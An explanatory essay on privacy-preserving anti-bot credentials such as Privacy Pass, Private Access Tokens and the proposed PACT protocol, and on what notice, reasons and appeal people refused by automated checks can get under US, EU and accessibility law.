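Most anonymous credentials for the web build on Privacy Pass. Mozilla dates it to 2018, when its developers wanted to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has since standardised it. A Tor user would get and spend a token like this:

1. The user solves a CAPTCHA. An attester, the service that checks the answer, confirms the result to an issuer, the service that supplies tokens.
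2. The user's browser picks a random number and disguises it.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. On another website, the browser hands over the number and the signature. The site checks that the signature came from an issuer it trusts, and the number can't be spent again.

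Small numbers show how the disguise works. Suppose the issuer publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and dividing by 55. The remainder should be the signed number.

The browser picks 7 as its token and 3 as its disguise. It multiplies 7 by 3³ to get 189, divides by 55, and sends the issuer the remainder, 24. The issuer signs 24 and returns 29. The browser removes the disguise by multiplying 29 by 37 and again taking the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 28. Multiplying by 37 cancels the 3 because 3 × 37 is 111, which leaves a remainder of 1. The website cubes 28 to get 21,952, which leaves a remainder of 7. This matches the token, so the signature is valid.

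The issuer has seen only 24 and 29, and the website sees only 7 and 28. Even with unlimited computing power, they couldn't match the two pairs, because 24 fits other tokens just as well. For example, a browser with token 13 and disguise 12 would also have sent 24. Some real Privacy Pass tokens use this method with numbers more than 600 digits long.

The token hides the link between the two visits, but Cloudflare warns that IP addresses, cookies, accounts and timing can still connect them. A token also shows which issuer supplied it, and Mozilla points out that this alone can reveal something about the user. If a newspaper issued tokens only to subscribers, for example, every site that received one would learn that the visitor subscribes.

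With Privacy Pass, anyone who passes the issuer's check can get a token that spares them repeated tests. It doesn't help people pass the first test, so someone who can't solve the puzzle gets no token and faces the same puzzle on every site.

Bots can collect tokens too. If a solving service charges $1 per thousand puzzles and each solved puzzle earns 30 tokens, a token costs the bot's operator about 0.003 cents. Issuers therefore have to ration tokens, and they can't easily take back the ones they have issued. In Cloudflare's example, a client that receives 100 tokens and starts to misbehave after a session or two can still use the rest.

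### Tokens that depend on the device

Apple's Private Access Tokens use Privacy Pass, but the evidence comes from the device instead of a puzzle. Each device gets a limited batch of single-use tokens, which Apple's system renews, so a bot operator who wants more tokens needs more devices. Suppose a second-hand phone costs $100 and gets 100 tokens a day for a year. Each token then costs about 0.27 cents. That is too much for a scraper that earns 0.1 cents per page and uses one token on each, but almost nothing for a ticket reseller.

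These tokens go to people whose devices Apple vouches for. Everyone else gets whatever check the site used before. Mozilla credits the system with protecting privacy and showing that rate limits work, but objects that it requires the manufacturer to have overall control of the device. Someone who replaces the operating system on their own computer can't get the manufacturer's approval for it. Apple can't simply let other organisations vouch for people, because the tokens protect privacy only if the party that vouches and the party that issues them don't collude, and on the open web one company could do both.

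Google's Web Environment Integrity, which the company abandoned in 2023, would have gone further by giving websites a statement about each visitor's browser, operating system and device. According to Mozilla, users would have lost control to both the attester, which decided which devices and systems to approve, and the website, which decided which software to accept. If sites had admitted only approved browsers, nobody could realistically have built a new browser.

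Google's engineers foresaw part of this problem, and in their public explanation of the proposal they considered a "holdback", in which a small share of approved devices would deliberately send no statement. A site that refused every visitor without a statement would then turn away some customers with approved devices, so it would have a reason to keep another way in. Mozilla and other critics weren't satisfied, and a site could still have let in visitors who sent no statement but treated them worse.

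### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (2024, revised in 2025), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes tying the credential to a person instead of a device. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing whose it is. Each site sees a different pseudonym for the holder, which stays the same when they return, so sites can't combine their records.

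On the ticket site, this would make a limit of four tickets per person much harder to evade. A buyer who deleted their cookies would still have the same pseudonym. But a reseller who makes $200 on four tickets could pay someone $50 for the use of their credential and keep $150. The credential proves that a real person obtained it, but not that the same person is using it now.

Who can get a credential depends on the issuer. A government that asks for a birth certificate excludes people who don't have one, and an issuer that scans irises excludes people who refuse the scan. Having several issuers would help, but if five issuers each give everyone one credential, a determined buyer can collect all five and buy 20 tickets instead of four. Adler and colleagues list fair access, free expression and the power of issuers among the problems to solve before anyone introduces such a system widely.

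Potential users may want features that make these problems worse. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, interviewed 23 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants suggested regular biometric checks, credentials that expire, and government supervision of the issuing system, among other features. Each of these could make the credential more trustworthy, but would also give some people another chance to lose it or another reason not to apply. The study is small, and its online interviews would have missed people who are rarely online.

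### How PACT divides the work

*Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* adds Shopify, which provides software for online shops, to the list and says the group plans to submit the protocol for standardisation.

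PACT doesn't try to establish that a visitor is human. It lets a site limit how much each visitor can do, and spreads the task of vouching for visitors among many organisations. The design has four parts:

- An Anchor is an organisation that already has some reason to trust a user, such as a paid subscription, an account in good standing or a verified phone number.
- An Endorsement is a single-use token that the Anchor gives the user.
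- A Moderator sets and enforces the rate limit for a website. Often this is the website itself.
- A Credential is a token from the Moderator with a hidden balance, which the Moderator can raise or lower without seeing it.

Suppose a VPN company acts as an Anchor and gives each subscriber one Endorsement a month. A subscriber visits the ticket site for the first time, with no cookies and an IP address shared with strangers. The browser exchanges the Endorsement for a Credential from the ticket seller, with a starting balance of 20 requests. After an ordinary purchase, the seller adds 50. If the visitor starts trying stolen passwords, the seller can decline to renew the Credential. Deleting the Credential doesn't help, because the visitor would need another Endorsement to get a new one.

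Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, describe the same roles in a more technical draft. They work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, and the draft appears to be the basis for PACT. Together with Mozilla's account, it shows what each party should learn:

| Party | What it learns | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | That the user met its conditions and received an Endorsement | Where and when the user spends it |
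| Moderator, when it issues a Credential | That one of the Anchors it trusts vouched for the visitor | Which Anchor, and who the visitor is |
| Moderator, on later visits | Whether the Credential passes its test | The balance, and any link to earlier visits |
| Website | Whether the visitor has a valid Credential within the limit | The visitor's identity and activity elsewhere |

These protections should hold even if the Anchor and the Moderator share their records. But they depend on the Moderator trusting several Anchors, because a Moderator that trusts only one knows which Anchor vouched for every visitor. If a browser fetches an Endorsement from a bank and uses it on another site a second later, the two companies could also guess from the timing that both requests came from the same customer. The draft therefore discourages fetching Endorsements right when they are needed.

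Bots can use PACT too, but it limits how many requests they can make. An abusive visitor who can make X requests before losing a Credential and holds E Endorsements can make X × E requests in total, so 20 requests per Credential and three Endorsements allow 60. Trusting more Anchors lets more people in, but it also raises E. An ordinary person might have a relationship with three of a site's 30 Anchors, while a bot operator could try to sign up with all 30.

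PACT doesn't seem to have been in use by early December 2026. Schlesinger (2026) reported in May that participants in a design meeting had agreed to seek wider comment at an IETF gathering in Vienna. The IETF then opened a mailing list to discuss the architecture but did not yet set up a formal working group. On 31 July, Manic (2026) told site owners in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* to start working out which of their visitors would need it. The July draft has no formal standing as a standard and expires on 7 January 2027 unless updated. Its section on how Moderators would identify which Anchors vouch for too many bots contains only a note about what to write there.

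### What happens to people without an Endorsement

PACT's design includes a fallback for people no Anchor will vouch for. Mozilla says a site could offer them a CAPTCHA, account creation or a login through another company, then issue a Credential as usual. The system would therefore degrade "to today's experience rather than locking the user out".

One objection is that today's repeated puzzles and compulsory logins are the harm PACT is supposed to remove. If Mozilla is right about how well bots solve CAPTCHAs, a site that gives a useful balance to anyone who solves one will also attract bots, and may then make the puzzle harder or stop offering it.

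The fallback may also get worse as PACT succeeds. Suppose that on the ticket site, 5% of the 300 bots manage to get Credentials, while more and more of the 700 people do:

| Share of people with Credentials | People without | Bots without | Bots among visitors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 490 | 285 | 37% |
| 70% | 210 | 285 | 58% |
| 95% | 35 | 285 | 89% |

Lacking a Credential is only weak evidence of being a bot at first, but it becomes suspicious once most people have one, much as silence does in the unravelling argument. A seller who refuses anyone more than 50% likely to be a bot would start refusing visitors without Credentials once about 59% of people had them. A seller who thinks a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a missed bot would start at about 90%.

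PACT also groups people who have no Credential with known abusers. Mozilla says that during ordinary browsing, a site learns either that a visitor has a valid Credential within the limit or nothing at all. A newcomer without a Credential therefore looks the same to the site as a bot that has used up its Credential.

The designers' main reply is that refusing to build the system wouldn't protect anyone. Cloudflare points out that "gates already exist", since sites now demand identification and block shared proxies. It argues that without anonymous proofs, sites will rely more on fingerprinting, accounts and demands that users turn off their VPNs. A browser could show users what a site requires them to prove and help them refuse, whereas fingerprinting usually happens without their knowledge.

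This argument works well for people who can get an Endorsement. A VPN subscriber who now gets CAPTCHAs on many sites could avoid most of these CAPTCHAs without giving up any privacy. People who pass the fallback check would also benefit, because after one puzzle they would have a Credential, could build up its balance through good conduct, and would no longer stand out from other holders. Neither a cookie-based record nor a credit file allows that without tracking the person.

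But the reply compares PACT with the web at the time PACT is introduced. It doesn't address the worry about what sites will do once most visitors have Credentials. The design doesn't require sites to keep the fallback, and the draft notes that even a Credential doesn't entitle its holder to admission.

A holdback like the one Google considered would help a little. If browsers withheld 5% of Credentials at random when 95% of people had them, the number of people without one would rise from 35 to about 68, and the share of bots among visitors without one would fall from 89% to 81%. Many site owners would still be suspicious of these visitors. But half of the people they refused would be customers who usually had no trouble, and the owners would be more likely to hear about the refusals. Safari could have a similar effect for a while. Apple isn't among the five companies that announced PACT,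 and if Safari's users arrive without Credentials, few site owners would be willing to turn them all away.

The choice of Anchors matters as much as the fallback. A Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every new Credential that rests on an Endorsement the same starting balance. Mozilla says that in practice this means setting the balance for the weakest Anchor. Suppose a phone company's Endorsements would justify 100 requests, but those of a public library, which gives a card to anyone who asks, would justify only 10. If the seller accepts both, everyone starts with 10. The seller could give most customers a higher starting balance by dropping the library, but the library may be the only Anchor available to someone without a phone contract.

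Schlesinger and colleagues expect adjustable limits to reduce this pressure, because a site can accept a less reliable Anchor if each mistake does little harm. That should work for the news site, where ten stolen pages cost a cent, but it is less convincing for concert tickets. Mozilla itself warns that sites may choose Anchors conservatively, which could create a new kind of gatekeeper.

### Decentralized, anonymous and accountable

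Cloudflare says all these designs face a trilemma, because it is hard for an access control system to have more than two of three properties: decentralization, anonymity and accountability.

The web is decentralized and anonymous by default. Anyone can visit a site with any software, but a blocked visitor can come back as someone new. Accounts make visitors accountable, and many companies can offer them, but visitors then have to identify themselves and may reveal their activity to a third party. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs someone to write and enforce rules. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that achieves both for the same party. Its closest example is the certificate system websites use to prove their identity, in which authorities that break the rules face consequences. That system holds websites accountable, but visitors have no equivalent.

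PACT aims for all three. Visitors stay anonymous, bad conduct lowers their balance, and no central body chooses the Anchors or Moderators. Cloudflare considers decentralization mandatory but admits it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system.

Decentralization looks like the hardest of the three to keep. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that larger Moderators have an advantage, because they see more of each visitor's behaviour and can apply one rate limit across more sites. A bot allowed 20 requests on each of 100 separate sites can make 2,000, but only 20 if the sites share a Moderator. Small sites would have a good reason to join a large Moderator. If that Moderator wrongly downgraded someone's Credential, that person would have trouble on all 100 sites. Mozilla replies that websites can already do this with shared accounts and that each site remains free to change its Moderator,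 but users can't make that choice.

Some press coverage of PACT raised the same concern. Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, saw PACT as giving Cloudflare control over infrastructure that AI agents will need. *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade report, says that some browsers, habits or network signals might make tokens harder to get, although earlier technical discussions suggest that Google's and Mozilla's developers don't want to exclude particular hardware or software. The report also warns that people might have to negotiate with publishers to have their visits or software accepted.

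Cloudflare itself warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A token that now shows its holder solved a puzzle could later show that they own an approved device or have an Apple or Google account. Hiding which Anchor vouched for a visitor protects them only partly. If a Moderator accepts only Anchors that check passports, it will still know that the visitor has a passport.

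*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultant's briefing for public services and established businesses, already recommends such a requirement for AI agents, with the rule "No signature, no entry". The rule makes it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent, but it would also exclude a harmless home-built agent whose builder had no signature the service recognised.

Cloudflare guards against this with a test of whether people can still reach the web using a device and browser they built themselves. A web that required Private Access Tokens or Web Environment Integrity would fail the test. Personhood credentials and PACT could pass, because neither has to depend on approved hardware. A home-made browser would still need to handle the tokens correctly, and it might be easy to recognise from other details because so few browsers would be like it.

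Cloudflare's test is too narrow, though, because it covers only whether people can choose their equipment. A person with an ordinary laptop and browser may have no phone contract, subscription or established account, so PACT could pass the test while that person still had no Anchor. A better test would also cover whether someone with no existing relationship with any company can get in.

### If the cryptography turns out to be weak

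On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is not known whether the weaknesses affect these tokens.

A weakness could let bots forge tokens, or let someone trace the people who use them. In the example above, anyone who learned the issuer's secret number, 27, could sign unlimited tokens. They still couldn't match 24 to 7, so past users would remain anonymous. Other methods may hide users less securely, and anyone who kept old records could then identify people years later.

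Schlesinger and colleagues want the privacy of their design to survive even an attacker with a powerful quantum computer, but they accept that such an attacker could forge tokens, because forgery would affect only future visits. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) examined the quantum threat to such protocols a month before the joint statement. If forgery became possible, sites would have to stop accepting the affected tokens, and everyone who relied on them would need the fallback at once.

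### People who send an AI agent

People who use AI agents can become opaque in a new way, because the website interacts with the agent instead of them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published in November, discusses agents that run on a company's computers and act for many customers. Its examples are Muse from Meta and dots from OpenAI, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026).

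The post argues that sites could once block such intermediaries and ask people to visit directly, but that this will stop working if most traffic comes from agents. It gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for when it might exceed human traffic. Cloudflare proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which users and sites keep the same relationship and security responsibilities whether or not an agent comes between them. A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable the person behind the agent, the agent itself and its operator.

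Blocking a whole agent service, like blocking a shared IP address, also shuts out honest users. Suppose 1,000 people use one service to visit the ticket site, and ten of them are trying stolen passwords. Blocking the service stops those ten but also refuses the other 990. Cloudflare made this point in an earlier post, using an example in which the honest users were trying to order pizza.

Cloudflare now offers its customers a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one user of a shared agent, so the ticket seller could block only the ten. But the code has to stay the same long enough for a block to work, so the site can also connect that user's visits, which a PACT Credential wouldn't allow. The code also depends on the operator, because a blocked user can return with a new one if the agent service lets people open free accounts.

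The November post also announced a coalition on "Trusted Agent Delegation", which will take proposals to standards bodies. Rijo notes that Cloudflare didn't name the coalition's members, so it isn't clear whether any of them represent the people who use agents.

PACT offers two ways for an agent to gain access to a site. The agent can use its user's Credential, and the site then can't tell from the Credential whether the person or the agent is visiting. The user is responsible for what the agent does, so an agent that sends hundreds of requests in a few minutes could use up a balance the user had built up over months. Alternatively, the agent's operator can act as an Anchor and vouch for all its agents. This protects the user's balance and lets sites treat agents differently from people, but it also makes it easy to refuse every agent.

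Other systems identify the agent more directly. Web Bot Auth, which OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service use, lets an operator sign its requests so that a site knows which company they came from. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* presents it alongside PACT, which lets a site that already knows a person from their login or purchases vouch for them. Fortune (2026) describes another Cloudflare service that gives users a permanent web address to assign to their agents and lets them use a pseudonym. The pseudonym hides the user's name, but shops that receive the same address can still compare what its owner bought.

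Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agents could reveal more about people than browsing does. A record of visits to airline websites suggests that someone is planning a trip. The person's instructions to an agent might reveal a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Flanagan points out that a site can check whether an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it. For many tasks, the site may not need to identify the agent at all.

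One of Flanagan's examples is a disabled person who needs help to navigate websites. Such a person may send an agent because they can't solve the site's puzzles, and may lack a Credential for the same reason. The agent then has no Credential to present, so it reaches the site as an automated visitor with no one to vouch for it. Loosemore's briefing has a strict rule on signatures, but it also recommends safeguards for software that arrives with no evidence. A service can cap the agent's spending, ask the person to confirm anything unusual, send them a receipt and let them undo the result.

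## Notice, reasons and appeal for people who are refused

An American lender that refuses a loan has to tell the applicant, who can then find out why, but a website that refuses a visitor may show only an error page. A visitor who knew that an ad blocker had stopped the site's script could turn the blocker off for one visit. Without that information, the visitor has to guess, and may try another browser, restart the router or give up.

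### What a lender has to tell a refused borrower

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refusal of credit is an "adverse action". America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a trade association's guide, quotes the rules for the notice a lender must send. The lender must tell the applicant in writing what it has done, and name itself and the federal agency that oversees it. It must also either give specific reasons or explain that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and will receive them within 30 days of asking.

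A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It has to give the main reasons, and the sample forms in *Appendix C to Part 1002* include "no credit file" and "limited credit experience". A borrower with a thin file can therefore learn that the lender had too little information rather than bad information. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies. Under the Act, people are told that negative information counted against them and have 60 days to ask for details, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

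Regulation B also lets a lender with an incomplete application send a notice that lists what it still needs and sets a deadline. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that sends this notice and gets no reply has met its duty to notify. A website could similarly tell a visitor that its script didn't run and offer another way in.

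There is now less federal guidance on automated lending decisions. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In a later circular, it warned them not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the sample forms were still in force in August 2026. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

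These duties can begin before anyone fills in a formal application. In an example from the CFPB, a lender that tells someone it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has refused an application for credit. A ticket seller's website also evaluates information about a person before turning them away, but the seller isn't offering credit, and no general federal law requires it to give a reason.

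### Automated decisions in the European Union

European law is less tied to one industry. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a "similarly significant" way. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the result.

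In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company then "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the woman would have had nobody to ask how SCHUFA had reached the score, because the lender didn't know.

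Bot detection is often split in the same way, with a vendor producing the score and a site acting on it. A site owner who blocks every request with a Cloudflare score under 30 relies on the score completely and may not know what produced it. If the refusal affects the person significantly enough, the SCHUFA reasoning could make the vendor answerable as well as the site. No court seems to have tested that reasoning on a bot score.

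The second judgment, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), concerns what a refused person can find out. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing only €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough to let them understand and challenge the decision. A formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. For a website, that could mean telling a visitor that the same request with a cookie would have passed.

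Dun & Bradstreet also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that a company making this argument must now show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A bot-detection vendor could use the same procedure for details that would help attackers.

### When a bot score matters enough

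A bot check usually satisfies the first part of Article 22, because software makes the decision in milliseconds with no human involved. It is much less certain that the effect on the visitor is significant, because that depends on what the visitor was trying to do.

Courts have found significant effects in some disputes over online accounts. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* describes a Belgian court's ruling on Meta's treatment of the politician Tom Vandendriessche. The court thought that a shadowban, which hides a user's posts without removing them, affected him significantly because it greatly reduced his audience, but that removing a handful of his posts did not. It accepted that Meta could impose the shadowban under the contract exception, but found that Meta had not provided the necessary safeguards.

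In the Netherlands, four Uber drivers went to court after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in three of the cases. Nobody had heard those drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. A site therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

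By these standards, locking a trader out of the account they sell through is probably significant. Refusing someone a news article probably isn't, since they can read about the same events elsewhere, and refusing them a concert ticket falls somewhere in between. Being given a challenge would probably be significant only for someone who can't complete it.

The test also works badly when one vendor's score shuts a person out of many websites, because each site can say its own refusal was trivial. The SCHUFA judgment may help, because it lets a court examine the company that produced the score, but the court would still have to accept that the combined effect of the refusals counts.

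### Pending changes to Article 22

Article 22 had not changed by early December 2026, but the EU was negotiating amendments. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. Under the current rule, an organisation may struggle to show that a contract requires an automated decision if a human could make the decision equally well. The amendment would remove that obstacle. According to Turki, a study for the European Trade Union Institute argues that this would strengthen Uber's position against its drivers.

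Member states in the Council have resisted part of the rewrite. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept Article 22 as a right with limited exceptions, but accepted the Commission's point about contracts. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) also kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A ticket seller could therefore justify an automatic refusal more easily, but in cases serious enough for Article 22 it would still need a person to hear the complaint.

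The Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse some of the requests people make for their personal data, such as those meant to gather evidence for another dispute. The May draft would instead require the organisation to show that the person had an abusive intention. That matters to refused visitors, who may need their data to find out what went wrong. The member states agreed their overall position on 21 October, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February. Final negotiations can start only after that.

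### Restricted accounts

People with accounts on online platforms have clearer rights under the EU's Digital Services Act. If a service hides someone's posts or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must give them a specific statement of reasons that covers the facts, the rule they broke, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Platforms other than small ones must also accept free complaints for at least six months, and can't use software alone to decide them.

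Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, used both the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the GDPR against X. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X's software flagged one of his posts as a possible breach of its child abuse policy and restricted his account. X didn't tell him, and he learned of the restriction when other users couldn't find his account. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court awarded him damages. Leerssen (*The DSA's first shadow banning case*, 2024) believes this was the first award under the DSA. The court also found that X's help centre did not allow effective communication, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A separate order under the GDPR set a penalty of €4,000 a day if X didn't hand over Mekić's data. X appealed, and in April 2026 the appeal court again ordered extensive access to the data (Digital Policy Alert, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose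 user data*).

Mekić succeeded as an account holder whom X could contact. The duty to give reasons covers restrictions based on information the user provided, and it applies only if the service has the user's contact details. A visitor whom the ticket site stops at the front page has provided neither, so the duty doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a platform suspends an account because the owner won't supply a phone number, since the owner has withheld information rather than provided it.

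### Challenges that disabled people can't complete

Accessibility law can require a site to change a check that shuts out disabled people, though it doesn't give every refused visitor an explanation. Since June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has applied to online shops, consumer banking and some other services. It requires shops to make their identification, security and payment functions accessible, which should include a CAPTCHA at the checkout. Very small service businesses are exempt, and others can argue that a change would be a disproportionate burden.

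In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled customers. Courts disagree about whether it covers a business that exists only online, so a ticket seller's duties may depend on where the customer sues.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which many laws and contracts rely on, require sites to offer CAPTCHAs for more than one sense, but a site can do this and still exclude someone who is both deaf and blind. It is more useful to check whether each person has a route they can complete. Some people may have one only if a human can arrange it.

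### How an identity check can make exceptions

The American standards agency NIST describes such a route in its Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4), revised in 2025. The guidelines apply to federal online services that need to know who someone is, so the checks are stricter than a bot check. But they deal with the same problem, that an honest person may not be able to supply the expected evidence.

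Suppose someone applying for a benefit has lost their passport and has no bill in their name. An automated system would not take the application further. Under NIST's guidelines, the identity service can pass the case to a trusted referee, an employee trained to judge unusual cases. The referee can consider other evidence and decide based on the risk. An applicant reference, someone who knows the applicant, can vouch for their identity or explain their circumstances. A shelter worker might do this for a person with no fixed address.

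The guidelines also let an agency adapt its normal requirements if it assesses the risk and documents what it has done instead. People need a way to complain that is easy to find and use, and support staff must be able to overrule an automated outcome, a power Uber failed to show its reviewers had.

A ticket seller doesn't need to know a fan's name, so it could offer a simpler appeal. A support worker might accept an order number from a past concert, a short phone conversation or a credential from another organisation. None of these proves that a person is present, especially now that software can hold a conversation, but they may be enough evidence for a sale of two tickets.

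### Whether reasons help attackers

When a site explains its refusals, bot operators get the explanations too. If they learn exactly which mouse movement looked artificial, they can quickly fix their programs. This is a good reason to keep some details secret, but it doesn't justify giving no explanation at all.

Bot operators can already learn a lot about a site's checks by experiment. Suppose a site refuses visitors who lack any one of ten signals. An operator whose bot lacks one can add the signals in turn and find the missing one within ten visits, which takes a few seconds, while a person with one laptop may never find it. Explaining a refusal therefore helps the person more than the operator, although a score that combines hundreds of signals would take the operator longer to work out.

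Credit law suggests how much to disclose. The official commentary on Regulation B, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted, so "length of residence" is enough. A site could similarly give a category:

| What the visitor could see | What the site could keep secret |
|---|---|
| Our script did not run | Which results of the script count most |
| Your browser did not accept a cookie | How the cookie affects the score |
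| Too many requests came from your network | The exact limit |
| Your browser's details did not match | Which details, and the rule that compares them |
| We detected automated activity | The pattern or fingerprint that gave it away |

The reasons in the first two rows are the safest to disclose, because a bot's operator usually knows that the bot doesn't run scripts or keep cookies. They are also the most useful to people who withhold signals, who can then decide whether getting in is worth giving up some privacy.

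### Whether a site can afford human review

If the ticket site has 100,000 visits a day and refuses all 25,000 opaque ones, reviewing each refusal for five minutes would take about 260 people working eight-hour days, which no ticket seller would pay for. If it instead lets opaque visitors browse with a cap on requests, it might refuse only 100 people a day at the checkout or the login page. One reviewer could handle those in just over eight hours.

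Sites should first review refusals that make someone lose money, work, an existing account or an essential service. Bots could still flood the queue with appeals, so a site might accept only one appeal for each blocked order or account. Someone who is refused a news article could get a reason and another challenge instead of a review.

For the remaining refusals, the site could publish how often it wrongly refuses people. To estimate this, it could pay 1,000 people to visit with their own equipment and count how many its detector refused. If the detector refused 20, the true rate for similar visitors would probably be between 1.2% and 3.1%. The site should also publish separate results for groups such as Tor users and screen-reader users.

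No published figures seem to show how often people win appeals against bot checks. Michigan's review of its fraud flags doesn't measure this, because the agency reopened those cases itself instead of waiting for people to appeal. Even a published success rate may not match the share of refusals that were wrong. The ticket site refuses 70 people and 180 bots. If 20 of those people and five of the bots appeal, and the reviewer judges every case correctly, 80% of appeals succeed, although only 28% of the refusals were wrong. A low success rate might mean that few refusals were wrong, or that reviewers see only the original score and keep agreeing with it.

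### Appealing without giving a name

People who withhold signals to stay anonymous may have to give up that anonymity to appeal a refusal. If a Tor user has to send a passport scan, the site learns far more about them than it would have from the cookie it wanted. The GDPR doesn't fully solve this, because a site that can't tell which data belong to a person doesn't have to answer that person's request for their data unless they provide information that links them to it.

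A random code on the error page can link an appeal to the refused request. Cloudflare's error pages include one, called a Ray ID, which a visitor can send to the site's owner. The owner can then look up the request, correct a faulty rule or issue a single-use pass without asking for the visitor's name. Because the code shows only that the sender saw the error page, a bot could send it too, so the pass should allow no more than a new visitor would normally get.

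Some appeals require identification. A person who wants to recover a bank account has to show that the account is theirs, whether or not they use Tor. Someone who only wants to read a page or buy a ticket should be able to appeal with the code and whatever evidence they choose to offer. The appeal form also has to work for people who were refused because of a blocked script, a missing cookie or their network address, or the same check will block their appeal.
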